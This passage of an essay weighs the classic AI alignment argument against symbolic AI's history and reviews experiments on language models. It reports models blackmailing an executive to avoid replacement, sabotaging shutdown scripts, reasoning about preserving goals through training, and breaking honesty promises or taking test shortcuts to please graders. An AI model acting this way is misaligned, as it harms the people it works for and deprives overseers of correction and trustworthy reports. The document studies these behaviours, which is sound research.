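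They found more support for the assumption that general claims will hold, because such claims tend to be true of agents with simple goals, and most proposed goals for AI are much simpler than human morality. They also gave some weight to the fact that each time critics proposed an easy way to avoid the danger, Omohundro and others who warned of it found a flaw. That record is evidence against easy solutions, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

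They concluded that Omohundro's predictions work much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They also thought his ideal agent could be a useful model even if no real AI matched it, much as economists use supply and demand curves that leave out most of what real buyers do. Designers could then explain where a particular system departs from the model and whether that makes it safer.

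## What experiments on language models say about the utility-maximizer picture

Large language models are the first AI systems general enough to compare usefully with Omohundro's ideal agent. Developers train them to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. Developers don't write down a utility function at either stage, so researchers have to test whether a trained model behaves as if it had one.

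### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible events to 23 language models, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the events in pairs, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model's choice can vary from one run to the next.

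They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Each event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the model wavers about it. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a goldfish has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

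The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits, became rarer, and the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three events. A model that chose at random would have them in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

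This partly answers Shah's objection that a utility function can fit any behaviour. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, while the fitted function contains only 1,000 numbers, and it predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, which nobody could do with the twitching robot's function. The finding has also held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

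Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected AI to become more coherent as it became more capable, so the trend supports their prediction. But they expected this because incoherent agents suffer losses and so have reason to repair themselves, and nobody in these experiments exploited the models or gave them a chance to repair themselves. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, which they suspect is due to overlapping training text. A model could have learned consistent preferences from that text without any pressure to avoid losses.

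The prompt also cannot reveal the preference gaps that Thornley discussed. A person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album will still say "A" or "B" if no other answer is allowed. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, but a decisive answer to a forced choice is weak evidence of completeness.

This matters for their most striking result, that GPT-4o's choices implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny any such preference if asked directly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revisited this comparison and found that GPT-4o mostly gave a neutral answer when the prompt offered one.

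Consistent answers also don't show that a model will act on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the questions were still hypothetical. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". A model can apparently rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

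Language models are less consistent about how much one option is preferred to another than about which is preferred. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also estimate that $20 would make up for getting the clock instead of the lamp. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize such answers. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own. It does show that a consistent ranking need not come with consistent amounts, and an agent needs both to weigh up gambles.

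### Do failures follow a consistent wrong goal?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein predicted, contrary to Omohundro, that more intelligent entities behave *less* coherently. This became known as the hot mess theory. The first evidence was a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence or by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were often ranked as less coherent. These impressions are weak evidence, since people may find it harder to see the purpose in complicated behaviour.

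Sohl-Dickstein later joined a more careful test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average.

| Answers given | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
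|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 and 14 equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 and 14 equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first two machines have the same average error, but only the first seems to be aiming at something other than 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed.

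They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be simply because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones but much less consistent.

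Size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

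These results support the hot mess theory on long tasks, but "more incoherent" here means only that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error. A model can become more incoherent in this sense even when its bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

Inconsistency can also be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. It may still be able to check its work in other ways.

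The choice of tasks limits the result more seriously. Researchers need to know the right answer to measure bias, so they mostly chose tasks where training pushes models toward what their developers intend. The classic argument is about training that pushes them toward something else. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the resulting errors could come to dominate as the model gets better at everything else.

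They also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because systems that optimize a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems. This argument has the same flaw as the claim that few possible goals match human values. Developers don't choose at random from the possibilities, and RL in particular selects for systems that get results.

### Do survival and goal protection appear unasked?

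Researchers have tested whether language models resist being replaced or switched off, as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had 16 models handle email for a fictional company. Each model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more.

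One explanation is that Claude was role-playing. The emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, and leave few options besides blackmail, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction may be continuing a familiar story. The researchers could partly check this because Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it misbehaved because it knew nothing was at stake. Role-play is still possible, since a model can write "this is real" as part of the story.

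Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a plainer conflict in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through simple problems on a computer and learned that it would shut down before they finished. Some sabotaged the shutdown program, 97 per cent of the time in one set of conditions, and some did so even when instructed not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on wording, including how clear the instruction was and whether the prompt mentioned the model's survival.

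Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, the one to finish the problems or the one to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then stopped interfering with the shutdown.

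Their result undermines the idea that these models had a drive to survive for its own sake. It is less damaging to instrumental convergence, which never required such a drive. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its work is doing roughly what Omohundro described. But his robot has a fixed goal, so adding a sentence to its instructions would not make it cooperative. These models seem to have taken most of their aims from the prompt, so one more sentence could change what they were trying to do.

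Mazeika and colleagues' evidence on power covers only stated preferences. Models of all sizes moderately favoured events that would give them influence without force. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which the classic argument does not predict. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. This fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but the researchers note that it does not show models actively resisting changes.

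*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a more natural example of goal protection, found by accident. While reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its own training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

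GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. This concerns Højmark and Newman because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the model developed this habit of reasoning from thinking about graders and scores during RL. If so, it differs from Bostrom's agent, which would start from a final goal and work out that it should protect it. They report that the reasoning occurs, but they do not report that it guides the model's behaviour in general.

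All these results are harder to interpret because the models may have suspected they were being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may act out the ending that a dramatic scenario seems to call for. The GLM-5.3 transcripts are more convincing in one way, since nobody designed the tests to provoke this reasoning, but the model still believed it might be in training.

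### What training instils

Even if a model's aims come mostly from its prompt, training might still give it a more general aim that it brings to every prompt, and the leading candidate is getting a high score. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) listed systems that seek reward among the possible products of training, well before anyone measured reward-seeking in a frontier model. But Turner had argued in 2022 that a trained network need not seek reward at all.

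AI models now often take shortcuts that raise their scores, such as writing code that handles only the cases in a test or playing down problems in their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and evaluations. A shortcut alone doesn't show whether a model is trying to score well, because the model can learn it as a habit without any idea of what a grader is.

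A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what people want act alike whenever the grader rewards what people want, so they are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes.

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. According to these, the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
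3. They trained the other copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

A model guided by the leadership's wishes should break its promise more often in the second copy, and one guided by the grader should do so more often in the first. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single RL run that included no safety training.

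| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as in the 87 per cent condition. Coming to believe that honesty would earn a reward changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions again sided more with the grader. The pattern changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users and leadership or European law, with no grader involved.

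The researchers first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified each version's aim on a set of short programming tasks. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

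This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like a general aim, but it comes mainly from a single RL run at one company. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the different result could be due to the amount of RL, the RL tasks, or how well the model learned what the invented documents said. The result rules out the claim that any RL of this kind makes a model seek reward.

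Even in o3, the aim is narrower than a utility function over states of the world. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The same model might reason about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats. The researchers also can't tell whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model that sought approval as a means would be much closer to Bostrom's agent, and could stop seeking graders' approval once they had no power over it.

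Other researchers have tried to explain why such traits spread in training when nobody rewards them directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes the process. In its simplest form it is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers earn an average reward of 0.7, perhaps because they also contain more careful reasoning, and the rest earn 0.5. The average reward overall is 0.54, and the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.032. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises by 0.032 / 0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26 per cent in one round. The trait spreads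 because it occurs in answers that earn more reward, even if it doesn't help them earn it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during RL.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

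A rough calculation shows why. With 10,000 training attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 1,000 tasks, each such trick can earn at most ten rewards, but the habit of working out what the grader checks can still earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* had proposed the same hypothesis from a toy model months before the larger study.

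But arithmetic and careful reasoning also work across many tasks, so varied training should favour them too, and may favour them more if they earn higher rewards. OpenAI also found that training models on realistic conversations that rewarded desirable traits, such as truthfulness, improved their results on quite different tests, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undo it. What a model learns therefore seems to depend much more on which strategies its training rewards than on any design that all capable agents must share.

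### Was specifying human values the obstacle?

Early writers on AI risk often illustrated the danger with a machine that takes an instruction too literally. Mazeika and colleagues recall an example in which someone tells an AI to make dinner and it cooks the family cat because the fridge is empty. The example suggests that people would have to list everything they care about, which nobody can do. Cyc's staff had faced a similar difficulty with common sense.

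In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely removed this difficulty. His post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people. Asked about the cat, it would say no, although nobody had written a rule about cats. The argument is easier to follow if we split the problem of giving an AI good goals into two parts:

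1. Find a function V that rates outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would.
2. Build an AI that acts to bring about outcomes that V rates highly.

Barnett accepted that MIRI's writers had always expected a superintelligence to *understand* human values. But he claimed they had also expected part 1 to be very hard, meaning that people would struggle to get a usable V before it was too late. GPT-4 came close to being a usable V, years before any superintelligence, and he thought this should have made them more optimistic.

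Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that part 2 had always been the main problem. An AI can have an excellent model of what people want and no inclination to act on it. There is good evidence that they did not invent this reply afterwards, because in 2014 Bostrom had described an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and pursues it by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the AI might well understand that its programmers did not mean this and do it anyway, because its goal was the one they had actually given it.

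The early texts partly support Barnett. A reader of Yudkowsky's warnings about leaving out a single human value could fairly conclude that much of the difficulty was in writing them all down. Language models later learned most of that detail from text. Bostrom correctly predicted that an AI could know what people mean, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had led readers to expect that knowledge in a chatbot anyone could use.

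The experiment with o3's promises is directly relevant to part 2. The late version sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty, then broke its promise because it believed the grader would reward that. It knew the relevant value and acted against it, as Bostrom had said an AI could. A good V doesn't solve this by itself, because if developers use a language model's moral judgement as the grader, a reward-seeking AI will look for whatever that grader scores highly, including things that only seem good.

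Barnett's supporters can answer that the o3 versions had no safety training, and that developers get released models to follow ordinary instructions sensibly most of the time. Such a model can say without being told that the cat isn't food, and it also acts accordingly. Defenders of the classic argument reply that models will stop doing this once AI systems make plans that people can't check. Experiments on today's models can't settle that, but researchers can measure how often a model acts against what it knows its developers want, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether the rate rises or falls as models become more capable and developers improve their training.

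## How far the comparison between symbolic AI and alignment theory holds

When today's models behave well, defenders of the classic argument can say that the danger begins with systems nobody has built yet. Supporters of symbolic AI also appealed to future machines that would be larger or know more. Critics of alignment theory have published parts of this comparison, and people who accept the classic argument have answered them.

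### A new technology and the same conclusion

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, objected that Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion by about 2008, when he pictured AI as hand-written programs. She wrote that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", even though the book is about neural networks, which have a different architecture and learn by different methods.

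Her best example concerns values. The book says that developers "grow" AIs by training them and can't put morals in by hand, so we should expect these AIs to have strange aims. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft an AI piece by piece, and he still expected its values to go wrong, because they would shift suddenly as the AI improved itself into a superintelligence.

Collier argues that if the danger comes from superintelligence as such, it doesn't matter how developers train today's models, and the book needn't discuss it. If training does matter, facts about it that favour safety should count too. Current models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and their motives for misbehaving have not been very alien so far. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot responded with jealous rage when it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time of the review, 700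 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and open hostility of that kind was extremely rare.

It can be reasonable to reach an old conclusion from new premises. A doctor who suspects heart disease from a patient's symptoms may then find it on a scan. But the scan could have shown a healthy heart, whereas it is hard to say what discovery about AI would have led Yudkowsky and Soares to expect a good outcome.

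Until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on making such AI safe, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. It then turned to warning people not to build such AI. Its staff had evidently become more pessimistic about anyone making it safe, but they still expected the same outcome if nobody did.

### What the word "reward" suggests

Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, applied McDermott's 1976 complaint about wishful names to alignment theory. His list of misleading terms includes "agent", "reward", "utility" and even "power-seeking", the subject of his own best-known theorems. He thought he had wasted about 3,000 hours of his life because of such words, and that much of the case for expecting AI accidents comes down to "subtle word games".

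McDermott's renaming test can be applied to the sentence "developers train the AI to maximize reward, so it will want reward". Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. If it is called R0051, the sentence becomes "training adjusts the network to raise R0051, so the network will want R0051". The conclusion no longer seems to follow, and only an experiment can show whether it is true. The experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 had different results, so the word "reward" had obscured a real question, although the answer it suggests is sometimes right.

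Several commenters on Turner's post agreed that the terms mislead but denied that careful arguments depend on them. One said that a well-known argument for AI risk would lose nothing if its author replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed, arguing that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals an AI might have. Another commenter wanted critics to challenge arguments instead of language, since anyone who thinks a word has led to a bad inference can spell out what the word means and point to the mistake.

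One step in the classic alignment argument is that most utility functions give an agent reasons to survive. This step still holds if we replace "agent" with "system that picks the actions leading to the highest-scoring outcomes", because such a system can usually reach more outcomes if it keeps running.

An earlier step in the argument is weaker because it relies on the phrase "a capable agent", which suggests something that already pursues outcomes. "A system that passes difficult tests" doesn't suggest this, so a separate argument is needed to show that such a system will pursue outcomes. The wording makes this gap easy to miss, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the wording.

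### MIRI's reply and the rejoinders

Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on MIRI's appeal, quoted Collier's review and asked MIRI to explain why deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had not changed its case. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but said he couldn't speak authoritatively for Yudkowsky, answered that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux".

Sabien takes the argument to be about any system powerful enough to do what people ultimately want from AI, such as ending all wars or greatly extending human life. Such a system must be good at acting in the real world and at persuading people. Whatever technology it uses, there are far more ways to build one that doesn't care about human flourishing than one that does. MIRI had been saying that alignment would be hard even if people understood every part of the machine. Developers don't understand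 the machines they now have, so Sabien thinks deep learning has made the problem worse.

This is a reasonable answer to Collier's dilemma, because one reason for concern can apply to every architecture and another to trained networks in particular. It also implies that if the networks' opacity makes the outlook worse, learning to interpret them should improve it.

Sabien also compared the future to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. In the same way, he argued, Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about how AI would develop don't undermine his forecast of the outcome. But people are sure that Stockfish will win because it has an overwhelming record and its programmers designed it to win. There is no such record for a superintelligence, and the dispute is about whether its aims would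 set it against people.

One commenter in the thread replied that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than the book's claim that everyone will die. The commenter suggested that an AI might win and then make a deal with humanity, or might care about nothing and work as a tool, and argued that MIRI needs to know the "nuts and bolts" of how actual AI works to rule out such cases. Bouchard likewise thought that nobody would accept an argument that every imaginable kind of advanced AI is deadly simply because it is advanced. Bouchard thought MIRI had to assume something about the technology, but could not tell what Yudkowsky was assuming.

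Sabien answered that current models already showed things MIRI had predicted for years, such as deception, hacking and unintended drives. That evidence is relevant, but it comes from particular networks trained in particular ways, which is the kind of detail the critics were asking for.

To see how much of the case depends on the technology, it helps to separate the premises:

| Premise | What it depends on |
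|---|---|
| An AI with long-range aims usually has reason to survive and gather resources | Mostly on the aims, whatever the technology |
| A very capable AI will have long-range aims | What developers train it to do and what people use it for |
| Those aims will conflict with what people want | Training data, rewards, and how well developers can check the result |
| People won't notice and correct this in time | How fast AI improves, and how well people can inspect and control it |

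Only the premise about survival and resources is as general as Sabien needs. The premise about long-range aims might be equally general if the coherence theorems established it, but they don't. Sabien supports it with a different argument, that the work people most want from AI requires such aims. This is plausible but is a prediction about what people will build.

Collier and her critics differ most on the premise about noticing in time. She thinks MIRI's near-certainty requires a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, she argues, developers will have more than one chance. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replies that the book's scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. In his view, gradual progress gives developers practice on easier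 problems but still only one attempt at the real one.

Harms compares this to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect it. He therefore thinks current alignment research is relevant but insufficient. The analogy shows that practice can be useful even when there is only one attempt. It doesn't show how much the practice helps, because engineers who had already deflected a hundred smaller asteroids would have good reason to be confident about a larger one.

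### What Yudkowsky believed about symbolic AI

Relying on memories of a Facebook exchange, Bouchard had also written that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI more likely than deep learning to produce general intelligence. If so, he would have changed his mind without ever explaining why.

Another commenter disputed this by quoting Yudkowsky's *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), where he wrote that the systems people usually call GOFAI would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". In January 2026 Bouchard found the old Facebook comments and noted in the thread that the recollection was wrong on important details and that readers should treat it as unreliable. That leaves no good evidence that Yudkowsky ever believed in symbolic AI.

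Yudkowsky had rejected both symbolic AI and neural networks ten years before that essay. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) called both approaches "flat wrong". He wrote that thought doesn't arise from manipulating symbols or inside a neural network, and that people have to program it by hand, with lots of hard work. For instance, they would program analogy by breaking it down into simpler elements such as bonds and groups, as in Douglas Hofstadter's program Copycat.

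In 2000 the institute he had founded, which later became MIRI, denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the statement. Large language models have since shown that adding data and computing power to a fairly simple design achieves much more than the institute expected.

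The 2008 essay was more careful. Yudkowsky pointed out that neural networks had also gone 30 years without producing general intelligence, and said that neither this nor the failures of symbolic programs proved anything by itself. MinibearRex (2012), who reposted the essay for discussion, summarized it as saying that logical and neural-network AI are just two of many possible designs. Yudkowsky has since admitted that his scepticism about neural networks was a mistake, as Collier acknowledges.

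Collier therefore describes Yudkowsky's views correctly, while Bouchard does not. Yudkowsky rejected symbolic AI, but he shared its assumption that people would have to design a mind part by part. Sabien considers guesses about how a mind would be built a side issue. Logically, he is right, since someone can be wrong about how engineers will build fast cars and still be right that fast cars are dangerous. But if Yudkowsky used the same theory of intelligence to predict how intelligence would arise and how it would behave, the failure of the first prediction is some reason to trust the second less.

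### Five features compared

| Feature | Symbolic AI | Alignment theory | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading that nothing could refute | Any pattern a machine stores is a symbol | Any behaviour maximizes some utility function | Very alike, though both also have stricter readings |
| Lack of a rival theory | Logic is "the only game in town" | If AI won't maximize utility, "what's the alternative?" | Alike in form, but alignment theory now has rivals |
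| A threshold of unstated height | Cyc will learn by itself once it knows enough | AI will be dangerous once it is capable enough | Alike, though the threshold for AI has a clearer meaning |
| Suggestive names | UNDERSTAND, General Problem Solver | Reward, agent, power-seeking | Alike, but parts of the argument survive renaming |
| Dated forecasts that failed | A chess champion by 1967 | An AI that surpasses people, probably by 2010 | Alike in the forecasters, but the classic argument has no date |

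The question in the row about rivals comes from a comment on Turner's post. The commenter granted that utility maximization may be a bad model of future AI, but asked what else anyone could use. Newell and Simon could have asked their critics the same question in 1975. Today, one could answer that an AI might settle for a good enough result, fail in inconsistent ways, take its aims from the prompt, or seek a grader's approval. Researchers have found evidence for some of these behaviors in language models.

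Sabien says that people who expect AI to go well have no concrete plan for making it safe. If he is right, that is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that capable AI will maximize anything.

The threshold in the classic argument is in one respect clearer than Cyc's, which was a number of assertions that people could keep revising upwards. Harms defines the dangerous system as a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, but nobody can safely check whether a system has that ability.

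Harms also gives a reason why an AI below the threshold might behave well even if a stronger one wouldn't. A system that can't carry out a plan for taking over has no use for one, so it may never form one. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is only weak evidence of safety. Still, anyone who would count bad behaviour as evidence for the classic argument has to count its absence as some evidence against it. Suppose someone gives the argument a 50 per cent chance of being right. They think tests on current models have a 60 per cent chance of revealing blackmail or sabotage if it is right, and a 30 per cent chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, finding such behaviour should raise their estimate from 50 per cent to 67, and not finding it should lower it to 36.

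Someone who would have dismissed a reassuring result because the models were too weak can't consistently treat a worrying one as confirmation. So Sabien, who counts deception in current models in MIRI's favour, must also count honest behaviour against it, at least a little. Collier makes a similar complaint when she calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

The failed forecasts in the last row are Yudkowsky's. In 1999, according to the satirical post, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) before 2015, and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself beyond human level. A year later his institute expected its own AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Simon had also allowed 20 years for his forecast to come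 true.

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made these forecasts, and they weren't part of the classic argument. In 2000 his institute believed its AI would be friendly. The forecasts do show that he could be very confident and wrong about this subject. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasting record, makes a charge more relevant to his later views: that it was unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many possible objections. When other writers later published such objections, a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff.

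The classic argument gives no date, so it can't fail as Simon's forecasts did, but this also removes one way to test it. Yudkowsky did make one prediction about pace. Collier recalls him predicting that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Four years is very fast for a technology, but it has given researchers time to run many experiments on the models in between.

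### A warning, not a promise

The founders of symbolic AI were promising something, and Yudkowsky and Soares are warning of something, so the costs of being wrong are very different. Funders who believed the early forecasts lost some money. People who ignore a true warning about superintelligence could lose their lives. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, L the harm it would do and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, then the precaution is worth taking when

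p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the precaution against it, the precaution is justified when the probability of catastrophe is above one in a thousand. So a warning can justify action even when the evidence is much too weak to justify believing it. Sabien finds it very strange that critics demand an airtight case that a powerful new technology is dangerous, when its developers don't have to make an airtight case that it is a good idea.

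High stakes don't make a warning more likely to be true, and people can use them to argue for opposite policies. In 1999 Yudkowsky used them to argue for building superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because he thought it was humanity's best protection against nanotechnology. The satirical post takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion: if 10⁵² people could live in the future, even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, donors should therefore be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build friendly AI.

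Writers also disagree about how disruptive precautions would be. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organizations think such policies can't be implemented and would "tank the global economy". Harms replies that eight such chips cost more than $200,000, and that most people would never notice the rule and could keep using the AI they already have.

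Warnings are also harder to check than promises. Simon's chess forecast failed when 1967 ended without a computer champion. If governments act on MIRI's warning and no catastrophe follows, the outcome will look the same as if there had been no danger.

Another difference is that symbolic AI was largely a theory of how to build a mind, while the classic alignment argument is about what capable minds will do, however people build them. A new way of building minds could therefore replace symbolic AI, but the success of neural networks didn't make the alignment argument obsolete. This somewhat weakens Collier's complaint that the technology changed but the conclusion didn't.

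The closer parallel is with Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are *necessary* for intelligence, which covered every possible mind. Trained networks put that claim in doubt by being capable without built-in symbols. Similarly, a highly capable AI with no lasting aims of its own would be a counterexample to the claim that all capable AI comes to maximize a utility function. Today's language models come fairly close to being one, since they can help prove famous theorems but seem to take most of their aims from the prompt. Defenders can reply that these models aren't yet capable enough for the claim to apply.

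Finally, researchers now have better tests. Newell and Simon had no generally capable machine to study, so they argued from narrow programs and transcripts of people thinking aloud. Alignment researchers can copy a language model, change what one copy believes, compare how the copies behave, and look inside the network to find out why. Nobody could have tested the classic argument this way in 2008.

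### Two opposite lessons from the same history

This history could lead a reader to believe only what researchers can test on existing systems. Symbolic AI's general claims went far beyond what its programs could do, while speech recognition and translation improved steadily once researchers began to compare methods on shared tests.

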